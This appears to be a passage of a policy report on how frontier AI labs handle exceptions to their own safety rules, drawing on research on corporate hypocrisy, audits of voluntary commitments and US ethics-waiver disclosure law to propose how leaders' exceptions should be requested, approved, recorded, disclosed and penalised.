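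Candour can also backfire. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), researchers describe hypocrisy as damaging but find that admitting to moral nuance is "even worse". The two results are compatible because someone who admits a lapse still endorses the standard, while someone who takes a nuanced position questions it. This gives labs a reason to promise too much, since "We will never release an untested model" sounds better than a rule with four exceptions, even if only the rule with exceptions describes what the lab will do.

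The timing of the promise matters too. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that consumers saw a firm as more hypocritical when its statement about social responsibility came before the conduct that contradicted it than when it came afterwards. Labs are nearly always in the first situation, because a safety framework is meant to set out in advance what the lab will do. A lab could look less hypocritical by announcing its rules only after an incident, but then nobody could use them to predict what it would do.

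Disclosure probably can't remove the whole problem. *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Korschun and Troebs) distinguishes two reasons people see a firm as hypocritical, deceptive practices and mere inconsistency. A lab that openly drops a promise has deceived nobody, but people who remember the old promise may still call it a hypocrite.

### Apologising or denying it

Once an exception becomes public, the leader has to respond. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested two possible responses, apologising and denying responsibility. In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview. A recruiter told the applicant that her former colleagues blamed her for a tax return that understated a client's income. Depending on the version, they said she either hadn't known the tax code or had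 done it on purpose, and she either apologised or denied responsibility. In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether she was guilty.

All the ratings below are on seven-point scales.

| Accusation | Her answer | Integrity, guilt unknown | Integrity, guilt confirmed | Willingness to hire her, guilt confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
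| Ignorance | Denial | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

While the accused woman's guilt was uncertain, apologising worked better than denial if she was accused of ignorance, but worse if she was accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people forgive a single mistake because capable people make mistakes too. But they assume that only dishonest people act dishonestly, so they take an apology for dishonesty as confirmation that the person is dishonest.

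A leader who secretly exempts herself from a rule will usually be accused of dishonesty, which gives her a reason to deny it while the evidence is thin. Kim and colleagues worry that lying is punished too lightly, since the guilty applicant's integrity rating was about the same whether she had lied or apologised. But students were much less willing to hire her if she had lied, and regulators and customers face a similar decision about whether to rely on a lab.

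Every version of the tax return contained the same error, and only the supposed reason for it changed. A lab's leaders will likewise want outsiders to see a skipped test as an oversight. An investigator can check that explanation by finding out whether the leaders knew the rule applied and what they stood to gain from ignoring it.

The students were judging a stranger, not a company they had dealt with for years. Kim and colleagues also did not test responses that a company can make and a job applicant can't, such as changing its rules or dismissing the executive. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite research suggesting that people find a response more sincere when it refers to changes in procedure. A lab that admits a hidden exception should therefore also explain what it will change to prevent another.

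### Have the companies kept their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google and Apple made eight commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

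A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A lab that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed, and the companies had never promised to publish most of this information. The method also can't detect hidden exceptions. If a chief executive ignores the lab's published rule restricting access to its weights, the lab keeps its point. One result does bear on leaders' power. Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources, and top-scoring OpenAI did not.

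In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

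Yet Anthropic's overall grade was also C+ in the previous edition, before the company dropped its pause commitment. The index averages grades across six areas, so a company can abandon an important promise without changing its overall grade.

The institute also urged OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. These findings show where leaders could make exceptions, but not whether they did. The institute relied mainly on public documents and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

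The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it gives companies credit for answering its own survey. One of the seven reviewers runs Encode, whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of misreading its own framework. The panel's grades are informed judgments, and someone who worries less about extreme risks might grade the same evidence differently.

None of this evidence separates the effect of leaders' exceptions from general distrust of AI companies. The two audits measure what companies disclosed and did, not whether anyone believed them. A single poll on trust in AI companies can't separate the two either, because people who answer "no" may be thinking of lost jobs, lawsuits over suicides or the summer's break-ins. Pollsters would need to measure trust in a company before and after an exception became public, then compare the result with trust in a company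 that had no such scandal. Researchers were able to make a similar comparison after Cummings's journey because Scotland and Wales had their own governments.

### Five audiences with different stakes

Most people will never read a safety framework. They hear about exceptions in the news alongside other complaints about AI, so one more exception may change few minds. The larger danger is that people will also ignore a lab when it is right. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) calls frontier labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

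Business customers can test a product and cancel the contract if it fails, but they can't check whether the lab protects its weights or follows its own release rules. The AI Safety Index doesn't give them that assurance because, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), its grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Customers may also gain from an exception that gets them a better model sooner, though they would be harmed if that model leaked their data.

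Investors often get better information, because a company that misleads them risks prosecution and lawsuits. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. But investors profit from early launches, so many will tolerate an exception that speeds one up. They have more reason to worry if an exception shows that the board can't control the chief executive, since the next one might hurt them.

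Governments can demand evidence instead of taking a lab's word, and some labs volunteer it. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the US government through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute examine their models. Disbelief can be useful if it leads to inspection or legislation. The risk is a delay before either arrives, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Officials can act quickly when they want to. In June 2026, days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security.

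Rival labs understand the technology best, and they may care most about whether a promise is real. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would stop only if other well-funded companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

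Secret exceptions could cause a pause agreement between labs to fail. Suppose four labs each decide independently whether to honour a pause, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. Any one lab can then be 73% confident that the other three will all honour it. If the possibility of secret exceptions lowers each lab's chance to 70%, that confidence falls to 34%, and a cautious lab might refuse to pause at all. An exception at one lab can therefore make the others less careful even if the public never hears of it.

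### Can a promise bind a company that doesn't yet keep it?

Outsiders may be wrong to dismiss every promise that a company isn't keeping. In 2013 Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that "aspirational talk", in which a company's stated ideals run ahead of its practice, can help improve that practice. Once a company announces an ideal, its staff and critics can hold the company to it. If people punish every gap between words and deeds as hypocrisy, companies may respond by promising less.

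The best example at a frontier lab is OpenAI's promise to halt development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level, which it made before it had such a model. Critics had a specific promise to quote after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and in August the company restricted work on Astra. But OpenAI had an embarrassing security failure to deal with and might have restricted the work without the promise.

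Audits can't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the White House commitments in the first round scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. They think the more likely explanation is that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better, though promising early could instead have changed how those companies behaved.

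The labs' response to criticism is mostly discouraging for the theory. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that every company had received a D or an F for its plans to control superhuman AI, and the same was true seven months later. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI stopped answering the institute's survey. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that the law influenced them at least as much as their earlier ideals did.

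The pause pledges are a harder test, because keeping them could have seriously harmed the companies' business. Four companies weakened theirs as their models grew more capable. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of its reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". The companies would describe their new policies more kindly, but the old wording did not stop them from changing it. Leaders feel little pressure to keep a promise they are free to rewrite, and even less if they can exempt themselves without telling anyone.

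In July 2026 the institute asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the safety advisers. By early December neither company had published a framework that did so. Anthropic's release pause of 30 November brought its conduct closer to the old promise, but its written policy did not change. Pausing without a written commitment is better for safety than making a promise and breaking it, but it leaves rivals and regulators with nothing to hold Anthropic to when its next model is ready.

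## How to write exception rules that also bind leaders

Outsiders can rely more on a lab's written promise if they know who can waive it and how they would learn of a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic specify only part of this in their frameworks. American public companies have had a fuller rule since 2003, which requires them to disclose when they excuse a senior officer from their code of ethics. Many seem to have avoided the rule, and labs can learn from how they did it.

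### The American rule on ethics-code waivers

After Enron's board waived the company's code of ethics for its finance chief, the New York Stock Exchange proposed reforms, which Congress adapted in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*. The section requires companies to promptly disclose any waiver for their senior financial officers, and to explain why if they have no code. The SEC extended these requirements to chief executives. The section doesn't forbid waivers or require companies to have a code.

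The company has to describe the waiver within four business days, a deadline the SEC cut from five. It can do so in a public filing or, if it gave notice in its annual report, on its own website.

The New York Stock Exchange lets only a company's board or a board committee waive the code of conduct for an executive. Nasdaq began to accept a committee's approval in 2023, and it also requires a way of enforcing the code, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Amends Rules For Waivers To Code Of Conduct* (2023). Nasdaq companies must also publish their reasons for a waiver, according to Mondaq's *Nasdaq proposes to amend listing rules regarding waivers of code of conduct*. Under these rules, a chief executive can't grant herself a waiver, and the public should hear about one within a week or so.

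### How companies avoided disclosing waivers

For *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Rodrigues and Stegemoller picked 200 public companies at random and found one waiver disclosed under section 406 over five years. They then compared the companies' waiver disclosures with what the same companies had reported under an overlapping rule, and separately counted every such waiver filed with the SEC.

| What they counted | Number |
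|---|---|
| Waivers that the 200 companies disclosed in five years | 1 |
| Cases in which one of the 200 appears to have broken the disclosure rule | 33 |
| Cases in which a company's code was too weak for a waiver to be necessary | 70 |
| Waivers that all companies filed with the SEC in six years | 36 |

When the SEC wrote the rule, it estimated that each company would report an amendment or a waiver about once every three years, which implies more than 300 reports from 200 companies in five years. Many of those would presumably have been amendments, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a single waiver is still very few.

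The 70 cases show the loophole, which is that a company must disclose departures from its code but writes the code itself. If the code forbids executives to do business with the company, a deal with the finance chief needs a public waiver, but if the code doesn't mention such deals, the finance chief can make the same one without any announcement. Rodrigues suggests in *From Loyalty to Conflict* that the rule may even encourage companies to weaken their codes so that they have fewer waivers to disclose.

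Investors generally didn't react to the waivers that companies did file. Rodrigues and Stegemoller think this is because companies disclosed only harmless ones, though investors might also have known about them already or not cared. Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, reads the study as describing two failures, company lawyers not following the rules and the SEC writing them unclearly. Clearer wording would help with the second failure but wouldn't close the loophole.

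Rodrigues and Stegemoller would replace the waiver rule with a requirement that companies immediately disclose any deal with their chief executive, finance chief or accounting chief, whatever the code allows. The SEC has kept the waiver rule, and its November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), doesn't list it among the rules to be amended.

California's SB 53 has the same weakness, because the state enforces a framework that the lab wrote. A lab that wants to bind its leaders could borrow the professors' remedy and list events that it will report even if its framework permits them, such as:

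- a release before outside testers have finished, or against the written advice of safety staff
- a session on an unreleased model with logging or monitoring switched off
- a copy of model weights outside the approved systems
- a change to the framework within 90 days before a release that the old wording would have restricted

Leaders who loosened the framework would then still have to report. They could still shorten the list, so only the board should be able to change it. A legislature could go further and write the list into law.

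### The request

Suppose a vice-president wants to show a customer an unreleased model before the outside testers have finished. She should ask in writing beforehand, naming the rule, the reason, everyone who would get access, the end date and the safeguard that would replace the test.

A standard form for exception requests is quick and makes them easy to compare, but people soon learn which boxes to tick. A letter takes more thought but is harder to check. A lab could use a short form with one open question: what is the best argument against this request? Someone on the safety team should also answer that question, and the vice-president shouldn't be able to edit their answer.

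Executives may want a separate, private channel for their requests. This would protect sensitive plans, but the staff who handle everyone else's requests would no longer see how often leaders ask. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for controlling access to model weights. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible, and anyone who wanted it would need a justification and another employee's approval. A chief executive could use the same kind of system as other employees, with fewer people able to read her reasons.

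### Who decides on a leader's request

Managers can decide most requests for exceptions from their own staff. A senior leader's request has to go to someone whose job doesn't depend on that leader, and a lab has three realistic candidates.

| | Committee of independent directors | Independent trust | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fairly good, unless the chief executive chose the directors or controls their seats | Potentially the best, if its members hold no shares and leaders can't replace them | Limited, because the lab pays the auditor and can hire another |
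| Information | Can demand any document, but usually relies on papers from management | Poor, unless the rules guarantee access to staff and records | Potentially the best, if the contract gives access to systems and staff |
| Power to stop a decision | Strong, if the board has delegated its authority | Only what the company's rules grant | None, beyond refusing to approve the controls or reporting a failure |

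The auditor is the weakest choice to approve exceptions, because it would later have to check its own decisions. It is much more useful for giving facts to whoever decides. According to Koch and his co-authors, Sam Altman said in September 2026 that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". Such access helps only if staff feel free to answer questions, and less than three weeks after Altman's statement, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who was METR's technical contact. He and the company disagree about the reasons.

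A committee of independent directors is the best default for deciding exception requests because it can demand the evidence and give an order. A full board spreads the responsibility more widely, but usually includes the chief executive and perhaps people who owe her their positions. A committee can leave them out and meet at short notice. If it doesn't answer by the deadline, the request should fail. Otherwise, an executive could get an exception by sending the request on a Friday night, when directors are less likely to respond in time.

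A trust is the better choice when the directors would themselves benefit from the exception, or when a founder controls enough votes to replace them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has some powers over outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, so a vote on leaders' exceptions would be a natural extension. But the trustees would need more than regular briefings to use that vote well, because even independent trustees would be poorly informed if they saw only management's account of a request.

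### What to do in an emergency

A leader who wants to shut down a model or delay a release should never have to wait for approval. Emergencies that require *loosening* a safeguard are rarer. For example, an intruder might be inside a lab's main data centre, and the only way to protect the weights might be to move them to a site that hasn't passed its security checks.

The lab could let any two of four named people approve the move, as long as one of them doesn't report to the chief executive. They would message the committee's chair immediately and write down their reasons the same day. The permission would lapse after 72 hours unless the committee renewed it. Having a director on call at all hours would make this procedure unnecessary in most cases, at little cost to a company of this size.

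The rule should also say that commercial deadlines don't count as emergencies. A rival's launch or an impatient customer may be urgent for the business, but waiting for the committee wouldn't endanger anyone. If a lab declares several emergencies a year, it should find out whether its ordinary procedure is too slow or its leaders are using the exception to avoid it.

### The record and notice to the board

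The record should contain the request, the safety team's answer, the evidence the committee saw, any dissent and the decision. It should also say what could change that decision. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A committee that lets the vice-president show her model to one customer could write that the permission ends if the outside testers find a serious flaw.

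The company secretary should keep the records, not the executive's own office. Numbering the records consecutively would make a missing one obvious, and a system that prevents anyone from deleting or backdating entries would expose dishonest leaders and protect honest ones.

The rest of the board can hear about each exception immediately or in a quarterly summary. Immediate notice gives directors a chance to object, but they can miss a pattern across separate notices, such as the repeated waivers before the Challenger accident. Leaders' exceptions are probably rare enough for a board to get both. The summary should group them by rule as well as by date, so that directors can see if a particular safeguard is repeatedly waived.

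### What to disclose

If a lab departs from a promise it made to the public, it should tell the public. It should do so within four business days, the reasonable limit American companies already follow for ethics waivers, or before the release if the exception concerns an untested model. A personal exemption from an internal rule matters mainly to staff and to any regulator that relies on the rule. A public notice could give the executive's position instead of her name, but the title "chief executive" would still identify her.

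Publishing a notice on the company's own website is convenient, but few people may see it there and the company can later remove it. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found website disclosure inadequate. A lab should therefore also send a copy to a regulator or another body that keeps its own archive.

Some exceptions are too sensitive to describe publicly. For example, a lab that announced it was keeping weights at a less secure site would tell thieves where to look. The lab can still give the full record to the committee and the auditor, tell the relevant government agency in confidence, and set a date for publication after the danger has passed. Meanwhile, it could publish a quarterly count, such as "three exceptions, one withheld for security reasons". Outsiders would learn little from one count, but they could ask questions if the number of withheld exceptions kept rising.

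### Expiry, review and sanction

An exception can end on a fixed date or when a task is complete. Ending it with the task fits the work better, but tasks tend to take longer than planned, so a lab should always set a date. An executive who needs more time should have to make a new request with new evidence. After two renewals, the lab should either enforce the rule or propose an amendment that applies to everyone.

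A later review should establish whether the executive stayed within the terms of the exception and whether the substitute safeguard worked. The auditor is well placed to do this because it didn't make the decision. It should also look for exceptions taken without a request. Suppose an executive opens an unreleased model 40 times in a quarter and fails to log four of those sessions. An auditor who picks ten sessions at random from the server's access records and checks them against the log has about a 70% chance of finding at least one unlogged session. Checking 20 raises the chance to about 95%.

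The lab should set penalties before it needs them. Fixed penalties stop a board from going easy on a successful founder, but they treat an honest mistake like a deliberate breach. A reasonable compromise is a fixed minimum for each kind of breach, which the board can increase, such as three months without access to unreleased models for anyone who disables logging. Executives' contracts should let the board reduce bonuses and shares for the same breaches, because the company may otherwise be unable to take them back.

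### What the White House Accord covers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

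It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates that Stan lists (with SpaceX in xAI's place).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | How it could apply to leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team could check executives' use of unreleased models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The contract could cover exceptions as well as models |
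| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The plan could include logs that no executive can switch off |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards could specify who may waive a control |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | The directors could ask for every exception granted to a leader |

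The accord requires nothing in the last column. Its terms, most of which appear in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), deal with what models can do and whether the companies' controls on them work. They don't mention waivers or what happens if an executive ignores a control. The executives signed the accord in person, but it doesn't expressly govern their conduct.

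It could reach them indirectly, because the auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and monitoring that a chief executive has secretly switched off isn't. But if the company's own standards let her switch it off, the auditor could find that everything was working as intended. Section 406 has the same loophole, because the company's own rules determine what counts as a failure.

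A lab could close the loophole in the minimum standards due in January by stating that no control exempts anyone because of rank and that only the independent committee can waive a control for an executive. The committee is the accord's most useful feature here because the auditor can report to it without going through the chief executive. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one by New Year's Eve and have no findings for a long time.

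### After a breach

When a lab finds that a leader has broken a rule, it should deal with the danger first. It may have to run the test she skipped, delete the extra copy of the weights or withdraw the model. The committee should also secure her messages and access records before anyone asks her about them.

The committee should then write the disclosure, since the leader has an interest in how it reads. The committee should state which rule the leader broke, how long the breach lasted, who was at risk and what the lab still doesn't know. Publishing a short statement within days and a fuller one later is usually better than months of silence, as long as the committee doesn't guess at the leader's motives in the first one.

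A leader who breaks the rules should get at least the penalty an engineer would get for the same breach, and the best guide is what the lab did the last time an engineer committed it. There is a case for a harsher penalty, because a leader can do more damage and may have ordered other people to help. But if the penalties for leaders are very severe, directors may become reluctant to find that a breach took place. A lab could apply the same scale to everyone and treat using rank to get other people's help as a separate offence. Staff who carried out the leader's order should usually get a lighter penalty than the leader, especially if they objected or reported it.

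Someone other than the leader should decide separately whether the rule needs correcting, after the committee has settled her penalty. Otherwise a change in the rule can look like an acquittal. If the board decides that the rule was pointless, it should also reconsider any penalties that junior staff received for breaking it.

Labs can also correct rules before anyone breaks them. A clarification is easier to trust when it doesn't decide whether a leader broke the rule. After readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company reworded them within six weeks.

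OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents includes finding the root cause, making longer-term fixes, and holding a retrospective "if needed". A lab could follow the same steps after a leader breaks a rule, but require the retrospective, because the people who decide whether one is needed may report to the leader.

The person who reported the breach will need protection after the investigation ends. Nobody should try to identify an anonymous reporter, as Barclays' chief executive did. If the reporter is known, the committee could require that it approve any dismissal, demotion or loss of access over the next two years, and could compare the reporter's pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues. A lab can use contracts to give these protections to contractors and other staff whom SB 53 doesn't cover.

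### Signs that a procedure exists only on paper

Any of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but several together should worry a director or auditor:

- The committee has never refused or changed a leader's request.
- The register of exceptions is empty, although access records show gaps in the logs.
- Approvals carry later dates than the events they approve.
- Different requests give the same reason in the same words.
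- Each person who signed says they were relying on someone else's check.
- Temporary exceptions keep getting renewed.
- The people who run the procedure report to the executives who use it most.
- Staff can't say who would rule on a request from the chief executive.
- The lab has punished junior employees for breaches but has no record of investigating a senior one.

An auditor can test the procedure by picking a rushed release and tracing it from the first request to the final review. If staff have to reconstruct the paperwork from memory, the lab probably didn't use the procedure when it made the decision.
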